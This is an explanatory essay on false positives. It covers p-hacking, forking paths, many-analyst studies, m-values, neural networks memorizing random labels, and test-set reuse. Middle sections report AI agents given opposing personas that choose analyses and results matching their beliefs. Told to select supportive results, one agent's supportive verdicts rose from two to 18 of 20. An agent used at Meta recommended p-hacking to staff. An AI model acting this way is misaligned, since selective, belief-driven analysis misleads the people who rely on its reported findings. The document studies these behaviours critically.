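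The result also complicates McLean and Pontiff's explanation, because the mined returns fell on much the same schedule as the published ones, even though the mining used no published research. The fall after publication may therefore not be a result of publication. Trading could still be responsible, since the mined ratios often captured the same themes as the published predictors, sometimes decades before anyone published them, and investors could have found those themes too.

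A real predictor may still be worth little to an investor. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated that the average predictor earns about 0.04% a month after accounting for trading costs and the decline in returns since publication.

Language models have now made it easy to supply a theory for whatever a search finds. For *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), Novy-Marx and Velikov mined more than 30,000 accounting signals and kept the 96 that passed a strict series of tests. They then had language models write three complete papers about every signal, each giving a different theoretical explanation for the same result.

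## One data set and many analysts, human and AI

Finance researchers search through hundreds of predictors, but a paper that reports one experiment and one test can come from a search just as wide. The researchers had to decide whom to include, what to measure and which model to fit, and they often had several defensible options. They can try one version after another until a p-value falls below 0.05, which is called p-hacking. This freedom to choose can also mislead researchers who run only one analysis.

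### Younger after a Beatles song

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used real volunteers and standard statistics to support a claim that could not be true. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental called "Kalimba", then asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. Adjusted for father's age, the average age was 20.1 years for students who heard the Beatles and 21.5 for the others, with a p-value of 0.040. Because the students were randomly assigned to the songs, the result appeared to show that listening to the Beatles had made them almost a year and a half younger.

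Every number in that report was correct. Simmons and colleagues then published a fuller version. They had tested 34 students, and a third group had listened to a children's song. They had checked the results after every ten students or so, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked ten other questions, about such things as political views, the mother's age and the square root of 100. Some of those answers could have replaced father's age in the adjustment. Without any adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

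To measure the effect of such liberties, they simulated 15,000 experiments on pure noise, each starting with 20 people per group, and counted how many had at least one permitted analysis that was significant at the 5% level.

| Liberty taken | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A: test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| B: add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
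| D: run three groups and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

About 18 independent tests would produce a false-positive rate of 60.7%. Testing more often during data collection makes false positives much more likely. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time.

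Simmons and colleagues considered a Bonferroni correction for these liberties but rejected it because nobody can tell how many of them contributed to a given result, and a vague rule for counting them would give researchers one more thing to adjust. Instead, they proposed requiring authors to disclose their stopping rule, all measures and groups, and the result without any adjustment.

### One test that could have been another

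Disclosure helps only with analyses that researchers actually ran. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that most researchers run one sensible analysis rather than test after test, but would have run a different, equally sensible one if the data had come out differently.

Let y be the data and φ the full set of analysis choices. If the researchers fix φ in advance and compute the test statistic T(y; φ), the p-value is valid. If they try many versions and report the best, they are p-hacking. Gelman and Loken discuss a case in between, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researchers run a single test but the data influenced its details.

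Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a researcher compares the averages of treated and untreated people separately for men and women, then tests only the group with the larger difference. If the groups are equally large and variable, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result. Choosing among more groups, outcomes and exclusion rules raises the rate further, and the researcher can still truthfully report having run one test.

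Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another fertility study, published in the same journal and year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy also combined red and pink, although a difference in either colour alone would have fit their theory. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

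It can be fair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, because calculating a p-value requires knowing what they would have done with data sets that nobody collected. For this reason, Gelman argued in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that the American Statistical Association was right to ask researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted, but that disclosure was not enough.

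The argument doesn't show how large the error is, because a reader can't see the analyses that a researcher could have run but didn't. One way to see some of them is to give the same data to many analysts.

### The same data, given to many teams

In one such study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

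Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same for brain imaging. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, they gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular regions. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images the same way. On one question, 84% of the teams reported an effect, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader of only one team's paper could easily have seen the minority answer.

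In a study that later researchers repeated with AI, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*). All the teams used the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should provide things like health care and housing. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reanalyzed the 342 models that a random sample of 20 teams had run. With each team weighted equally, 22% of the estimates were significantly negative, 19% were significantly positive, and 59% were not significantly different from zero. Only eight of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

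Some of this spread may not be disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because the data offered two measures of immigration and six of policy support. If immigration reduced support for housing but left support for pensions unchanged, two teams could reach different answers and both be right. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the variation in such studies to avoidable pitfalls. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a loosely worded hypothesis and data that seem suitable for it, rather than find the best test. Engzell's point limits what the spread shows about the true effect, but readers of a single paper still rarely learn which of the twelve combinations its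 authors would have reported if another one had worked.

The teams' political views may also have mattered. The original study found no strong link between researchers' beliefs and their results, but George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same teams in 2026 and found one. Among the 42 teams with a clear stance, those with pro-immigration views tended to report positive effects and those with anti-immigration views negative ones. The average gap was 0.028, which means the two groups differed by 2.8 percentage points in the change in welfare support they attributed to one extra percentage point of immigrants. Both conclusions about bias came from the same records, so the answer to this question also depends on how the data are analysed.

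### Agents with opposing beliefs

People choose their own beliefs, so a study of human teams can't show that the beliefs caused the gap. But researchers can assign beliefs to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) did this for the immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

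For each question, the researchers wrote two personas, short descriptions of a scientist with a particular belief. For the immigration question, one scientist wanted much tougher laws and the other wanted much looser ones. Twenty agents received each persona, for a total of 160 agents. All of them ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and received the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. The researchers did not ask any agent for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results as it worked. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

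On immigration, the average gap between the two sets of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. But the agents' z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors), which measure statistical significance, differed by 5.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.008, so analytic choices alone can produce about 40% of it from noise. The rest depends on something in the real data, probably associations that change sign with the method. Models that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative estimates, while models that used the flow of new arrivals tended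 to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents were about twice as likely as the others to use flows.

The agents' logs show that the two personas obtained nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a model to report. In one pair of logs, both agents had fitted simple regressions with slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated these estimates as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and controlled for those differences. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

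Reviewers mostly accepted the results. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) and passed both sides about equally often. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority. These rates are limited evidence that the analyses were sound, because another agent had already checked the code and repaired faulty standard errors, the reviewers read a summary of each analysis instead of the code, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The study does show that a reader of the finished report would have trouble spotting the selection, which cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes per agent.

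### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number to accompany the p-value. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how extreme the result would be across other data sets. Their m-value holds the data fixed and compares the result with those of other analyses. Suppose Π is a distribution over the analyses that a researcher might reasonably have chosen, and T is the result of an analysis drawn from it. The m-value of a reported result t₀ is

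m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

If 3% of the alternative analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.06. A small m means that the reported result is at the edge of the distribution, and perhaps that someone searched for it.

Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues sample them with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of the two personas and 20 more with no stated belief. They kept every model the agents tried, not just the ones the agents chose to report. Of the roughly 6,000 models, 4,392 passed the AI review. The whole set cost about $100.

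The middle 95% of these models had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The range of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average model's 95% confidence interval, so on this question the choice of model created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 models reported by the 42 human teams. If those models were draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the humans' statistically significant results, compared with 16.7% among the agents'. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

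### Do the agents' models represent the defensible ones?

The usefulness of an m-value depends on how well the distribution Π was chosen. Miao and colleagues prove that m-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when reports are drawn from Π, but the proof holds for any distribution, including a badly chosen one, so it can't establish that the agents sampled the right analyses.

There is some reason to doubt that they did, because the prompt told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice systematically and not to settle on one method early. The resulting models are therefore closer to a survey of the options than to a sample of what careful researchers would report. Human teams publish models they have decided to stand behind, so a fair comparison would use models that agents had selected in the same way.

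Agents and people also make different choices. About 20% of the human models belonged to families of methods that the agents never used. Alizadeh and colleagues compared models from two other agents with the 342 human models on 174 decisions, and no agent's model matched a human model on all of them. If human teams favour a method that agents neglect, their results can fall in the tails of the agents' distribution without any selective reporting.

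Standard errors may explain some of the excess too. The survey has about 152,000 respondents, but immigration varies only between the 107 or so combinations of country and year. A simple regression that treats all respondents as independent makes the standard error much too small. If answers within a country and year had a correlation of 0.05, the correct standard error would be more than eight times larger, and a z-score of −12 would shrink to about −1.4. The agents' models went through a stage that repaired such faults before they entered the reference set, but the human z-scores were entered as reported. An extreme human result could therefore come from an error in one model rather than a search through many. The human models are also clustered by team, with about 21 per team on average, so the tiny p-values that Miao and colleagues report for the mismatch overstate the evidence.

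The review stage may also let errors into the reference set. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 425 hypothesis tests with known answers and found that they often chose an invalid method. In one case GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points, used a linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. GPT-5.4 also reviewed the analyses in the immigration study. Rebuilding the reference set with GPT-5.4 as the analyst gave nearly the same ranking of human results (correlation 0.93), but two language models can agree because they have similar tendencies.

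Even a perfect sample of defensible analyses would show only how typical a result is, not whether it is right. Suppose 100 analyses pass review, and only two include an essential control variable. If those two give the highest estimates, their m-values are 0.02 and 0.04, and the best analyses look the most suspicious. A small m-value is therefore a good reason to ask how the researchers chose their model, but only weak evidence that they chose it for its result.

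### Beliefs and instructions

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration data to two newer agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and got a different result about the effect of beliefs. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief prompt changed which methods the agents used, but the average estimate changed only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

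Differences in design could account for this. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and averaged all the models in a run, so their figure leaves out the final choice of one result. They also compared believers with neutral agents instead of opponents. Miao and colleagues reminded their agents of the assigned perspective before every round, and their personas included advice to trust one's own judgement about which findings were credible, which goes somewhat beyond stating a belief. Their gap was close to zero in the first round and grew with each reminder, although it might have grown without the reminders.

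A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that concluded in favour of it rose from two to 18 out of 20. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, within the margin of error, so checking only the coefficients would have missed the change in its verdicts. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule set in advance, for example that four of six outcomes must be significantly negative. Under the new prompt, only two of 20 did, and most runs had no explicit rule to satisfy. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three to five.

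Bertran and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects of beliefs and instructions in nearly 5,000 runs with four language models and three data sets, one of them the football data. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between the most sceptical prompt and one that openly encouraged p-hacking. Their AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code, and rejected 57% of the runs under the p-hacking prompt and 23% under the neutral one. Many of the runs that passed the audit still reached the requested conclusion.

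Ordinary users make such requests without a researcher's prompting. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some employees asked it whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether it could find a valid reason to drop a particular date. Meta makes the agent call tested code for every number, which protects against arithmetic mistakes but not against asking for the wrong calculation. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after the fact, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

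### Preregistration

The most direct remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the analysis before seeing the data, usually in a dated public record. This replaces φ(y), an analysis that depends on the data, with a fixed φ, so the p-value is meaningful again. Researchers can still explore, as long as they report the extra analyses as exploratory.

A plan works only if it is specific and analysts follow it. "We will test whether immigration reduces support for welfare" leaves open all the choices on which the 73 teams differed. Those teams registered their designs, yet Alizadeh and colleagues count, on average, 1.8 times as many models as the plans implied. Claude Code wrote more ambitious plans and exceeded them by a factor of 2.6.

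Preregistration offers less protection when the data are already public. Anyone studying the immigration question can download survey waves going back to 1985, and a researcher who has read earlier papers knows roughly which measures tend to produce which results. Preregistration also does not settle disagreements. If 73 teams each registered one precise analysis and followed it, every p-value would be valid for its own test, but the teams could still reach different conclusions.

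When researchers use a language model to label data, for instance to classify thousands of documents, the wording of the prompt is one more choice they make. They can try out wordings in minutes and then register the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure, then running it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards, so that researchers can't tune the prompt to that model in advance. In the paper's sample of releases, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

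They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two arbitrary days, which should be half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a successful hack if it missed the true value by at least three percentage points in the desired direction. On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) failed for the diets. They also registered the experiment itself. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the preceding model failed on it.

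The diet figure is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a hack was so low. Someone who labelled 100 pairs of days by tossing a coin would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, and would fail to repeat that success 69% of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce a failure rate close to the observed 73%. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59 out of 100, and only two of the diet results that Thomas and colleagues list reach that. The protocol still works in such cases, since a new model acts like held-out data and exposes a lucky result. It protects less against a prompt that misleads every model in the same way.

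### Specification curves

Researchers can run all the reasonable analyses instead of committing to one. A specification is one complete set of choices, and a specification curve shows the estimates from many specifications from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Readers can see whether a result holds under most choices or depends on one of them. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who had run the Beatles experiment, published the method in 2020. An analyst can test the curve as a whole with a permutation test that recomputes every specification for each shuffle. Counting the significant specifications isn't enough, because they all use the same data and tend to be right or wrong together.

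The agents' 4,392 models form such a curve for immigration. Most of the estimates (71%) are negative, but the median is only −0.0017, a fall of less than a fifth of a percentage point in welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. Given one positive and one negative estimate, a program that saw only the models' descriptions and sample sizes could tell which was which 92% of the time. A critic can therefore often tell from a paper's methods whether its result was likely to be positive or negative.

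Someone still has to decide which specifications belong on the curve, which is why Thomas and colleagues doubt that such checks can stop a determined p-hacker. Seven yes-or-no choices give 128 specifications, and adding several variants of a favourable measure shifts the median even if every model is defensible. Using AI agents makes the selection depend less on one analyst's imagination, but it then also depends on the agents' prompts and personas. A curve also can't reveal a flaw that all its specifications share. No one assigned immigrants to countries at random, so if people tend to move to countries where support for welfare was already changing, all 4,392 models could be biased in the same direction.

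## Neural networks that learn random labels

The AI agents in the immigration study fitted about 6,000 models to one data set. Training a neural network is a search through far more candidates, and in 2016 researchers showed that such networks can fit randomly assigned labels. When trained on real labels, the same networks also do well on new data. Researchers still disagree about how fully they can explain this.

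### Training as a search

A neural network is a function built from many simple steps. An image enters as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. A layer's outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer has one output for each category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest output.

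The arrangement of the layers determines which functions the network can compute, and the weights determine which one it does compute. Training usually starts from random weights. The program measures the network's error on a few examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with other examples, often going through the whole data set many times. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, is a search over functions in which every possible setting of the weights is a candidate.

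### The experiment

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label on each of its 50,000 training images with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". As in a permutation test, this kept the images the same but removed any connection between them and their labels. The researchers then trained several standard networks with the settings they had used for the real labels.

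| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | New images, after random labels | New images, after real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One plain layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

After training on random labels, the networks did no better on new images than guessing, which gets 10% right. Training took only somewhat longer than with real labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels but got 0.11% of new images right, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

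Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the labels perfectly. The networks started fitting the labels sooner than they had with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because two random images differ more than two photographs of cats do. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but still learned something from the correct ones. Their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

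*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels, then continued training them on other images. The initial training sometimes helped, because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves, and sometimes hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

### What capacity can guarantee

Capacity, the range of data sets that a class of functions can fit, is easiest to limit when the class H contains a finite number of functions, |H|, which someone fixed before seeing the data. Take one of these functions and n independent examples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on the examples is more than ε below its error on new data is at most e^(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens to any function in the class is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to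 δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.029. If the best function gets 4% of the training examples wrong, we can be 95% confident that it will get at most 6.9% of new examples wrong. A trillion functions would raise the square root only to 0.039.

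The guarantee is useless for a class that can fit any labels. With two categories, n examples have 2^n possible labellings, so the class must contain at least 2^n functions. The square root is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, however many examples there are, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. For the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the square root is at least 1.07, so the formula limits the error rate to no less than 107%, which rules nothing out. Counting every setting of the small Inception network's weights, at 32 bits each, gives a limit of about 1,900%.

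More refined measures of capacity have the same problem. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best function in the class matches random labels, which is nearly what the experiment measured. A guarantee based only on the class and the number of examples must hold for random labels as well as real ones. With random labels, the small Inception network made no errors on its training images but misclassified about 90% of new ones. Any such guarantee must therefore allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training error and error on new images, even when the labels are real.

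Ordinary training reached functions that fit the random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that this also counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of that part the network's effective capacity.

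### Why counting weights doesn't measure capacity

It takes surprisingly few weights to fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different examples, each described by d numbers. The construction has three steps:

1. Use d weights to turn each example into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one. Sort the examples by this number.
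2. Give the hidden layer n units, and set their n thresholds so that the first switches on just before the first example, the second between the first and second examples, and so on.
3. Set the n output weights in order. The first makes the output correct for the first example. The second unit is still off at that point, so its weight can correct the second example without disturbing the first, and the rest follow in the same way.

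For the CIFAR-10 experiment, that comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network tested.

A single adjustable number can be enough if the formula is suitable. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes an equation by Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester that can fit any scatter plot with one parameter. Piantadosi used it to draw an elephant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, extends the idea to sounds and images with the formula

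f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α),

where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on numbers the data points, τ sets the precision, and α is the only parameter.

Boué's formula stores the whole data set in the digits of α. Suppose the data are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.50. Writing their digits one after another gives α = 0.257550. The first two digits give the first value. Multiplying α by 100 and dropping the whole number leaves 0.7550, which starts with the second value. Doing this again leaves 0.50, the third value. The actual formula works the same way in binary, and its sine makes the curve smooth.

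To fit 95 daily values of the S&P 500 at 8 bits each, Boué needed a single parameter, α, with about 230 decimal digits. After day 95 the stored digits run out, and the "predictions" jump about at random. α contains 760 bits, exactly as many as the data, so the formula hasn't compressed the data at all. You can see this by measuring the description length, but not by counting parameters.

### Good results with real labels

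The same networks that memorized random labels classified up to 86% of new images correctly when trained on real labels. Practitioners had usually credited such results to regularization, a set of techniques that discourage complicated fits. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images.

Zhang and colleagues turned these regularization techniques off and found that they helped but weren't essential. The small Inception network's test accuracy fell from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell further, from 78% to 60%, but was still far above guessing. Regularization didn't prevent memorization either, since a network with weight decay and dropout still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels.

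These results are consistent with the theorems about capacity. The theorems give conditions that guarantee a small gap between training error and error on new data, but they don't imply that a class of functions with high capacity must do badly. Something else must explain why training finds a good function among the many that fit the training data.

### A preference for simple functions

The most common explanation is that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to x^150. The fitting procedure penalizes each coefficient, more heavily for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to fit the noise exactly. The same model can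 therefore memorize noise and still give sensible predictions when the data have a simple pattern.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for a bias toward simple functions in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each untrained network computed. They measured a function's complexity by how much its list of 128 outputs could be compressed.

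An individual simple function came up far more often than an individual complex one. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels this effect, so simple functions as a group are about as likely to appear as complex ones. Choosing functions uniformly at random would almost never produce a simple one.

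The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. For any training labels, 2^64 functions fit perfectly, and picking one at random did no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained networks did much better when the target was simple. To test whether their bias toward simple functions was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting from more widely spread weights. These networks also fitted the training data perfectly but made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

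This experiment is stronger evidence than finding simple functions in successful networks, because it changed the preference and measured the effect. But changing the spread of starting weights may also affect training in other ways, and a network with seven inputs is much simpler than one that recognizes photographs.

The preference may come more from the networks than from their training. Wilson cites a study in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the training data, and those networks did about as well on new data as trained ones.

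"Simple" is also hard to define for a large network. In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). This works well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where Zhang and colleagues got an error rate of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images differently, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from 220 to 390. The size of the weights alone therefore doesn't predict how well a model will do.

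### Bounds based on compression

The finite-class bound charges every function the same price, but an analyst can instead decide before seeing the data to charge some functions less. Each function h gets a share P(h) of the total probability, and the shares add up to at most one. The union bound then gives

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Giving every function an equal share of 1/|H| reproduces the earlier formula. If a function's share is instead about 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits in its compressed file, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. However large the class is, the guarantee then depends only on the compressed file size of the network that training found.

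This bound can be lower for real labels than for random ones. Anyone who has the images and a network that fits all 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels can recover those labels, which contain about 166,000 bits of information. The network's file therefore can't usually be much smaller than that, and the bound is again about 107%. A network that fits real labels may compress much further because the labels follow from patterns in the images.

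The compression has to be extreme, though. For a network with no training errors on 50,000 images, the formula guarantees an error below 10% only if the file is at most about 1,400 bits (180 bytes). PAC-Bayes bounds, a related method, save bits by describing a range of good networks instead of one. Wilson reports that such work has guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have also obtained useful bounds for language models with billions of weights. Some recent bounds become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training.

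### Harmless overfitting and double descent

A perfect fit to noisy data sometimes does little harm to a model's predictions, though statisticians once took it as a sign of harmful overfitting. In work that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, Peter Bartlett and others showed that the fitted function in some linear models is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which absorbs the noise in the training examples and barely affects predictions for new examples.

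*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where predictions are correct almost everywhere, from tempered overfitting, where they are roughly right but clearly worse, and catastrophic overfitting, where they are useless. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels seem to show tempered overfitting, since their errors rose steadily with the share of random labels.

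Adding more weights can reduce the harm. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2019, but according to Wilson, others had described it at least three decades earlier.

Linear regression shows how it happens. Suppose we fit 100 noisy observations using independent, normally distributed predictors, choosing the smallest weights whenever several perfect fits exist. Standard formulas give the average squared error that fitting the noise adds on new data, in units of the noise variance.

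| Weights | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With exactly 100 weights, only one setting fits all the observations, and it often needs enormous weights to pass through the noise. With 1,000 weights, many settings fit perfectly, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly across all the weights. But it can spread out the real signal too. If the signal depends equally on all 1,000 predictors, the fit captures only about a tenth of it. Extra weights help most when the signal lies in the patterns that the fitting procedure favours, so this explanation also depends on the data having such patterns.

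Researchers have found double descent in deep networks as well as linear models. Wilson shows it in a standard image network as its layers get wider. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work that produced curves with any number of peaks, rather than just one.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. Polynomials and other familiar models behave the same way, and the bounds based on compression rest on decades-old ideas.

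Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree that this is a full explanation. The classical theorems show that a class with low capacity gives reliable results whether or not the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual functions, and which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. The compression bounds are valid, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions, and that fact about the data also needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons for it, such as how people collect and organize data, but endorse none.

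The two positions are largely compatible. A compression bound can certify a network that has already been trained and compressed, but it doesn't explain why training found a compressible network or why photographs allow one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues take a similar view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They think that simplicity and compression "capture important principles" but that researchers still need to work out how training produces them.

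### When the test data wear out

Theory rarely gives a tight guarantee of how well a model will perform on new data, so machine-learning researchers rely on held-out data. They often reuse the same test set for years, and each score they see can influence the next model they build. This adaptive reuse can make test scores much more misleading than testing the same number of models chosen in advance would.

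Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples in two equally common categories. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees the score for each. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then combine all 1,000 by majority vote. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on this test set, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined guesses score about 60%, but they would score 50% on new data.

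If the person had fixed 1,001 sets of guesses in advance, then by the finite-class bound, with 95% probability, none would have scored more than 2.2 percentage points above its true accuracy. But the last set depended on the previous 1,000 scores. Even if it depended only on whether each score was above or below 50%, it could have been any of 2^1000 different sets. With that many possible sets, the bound is 19 percentage points.

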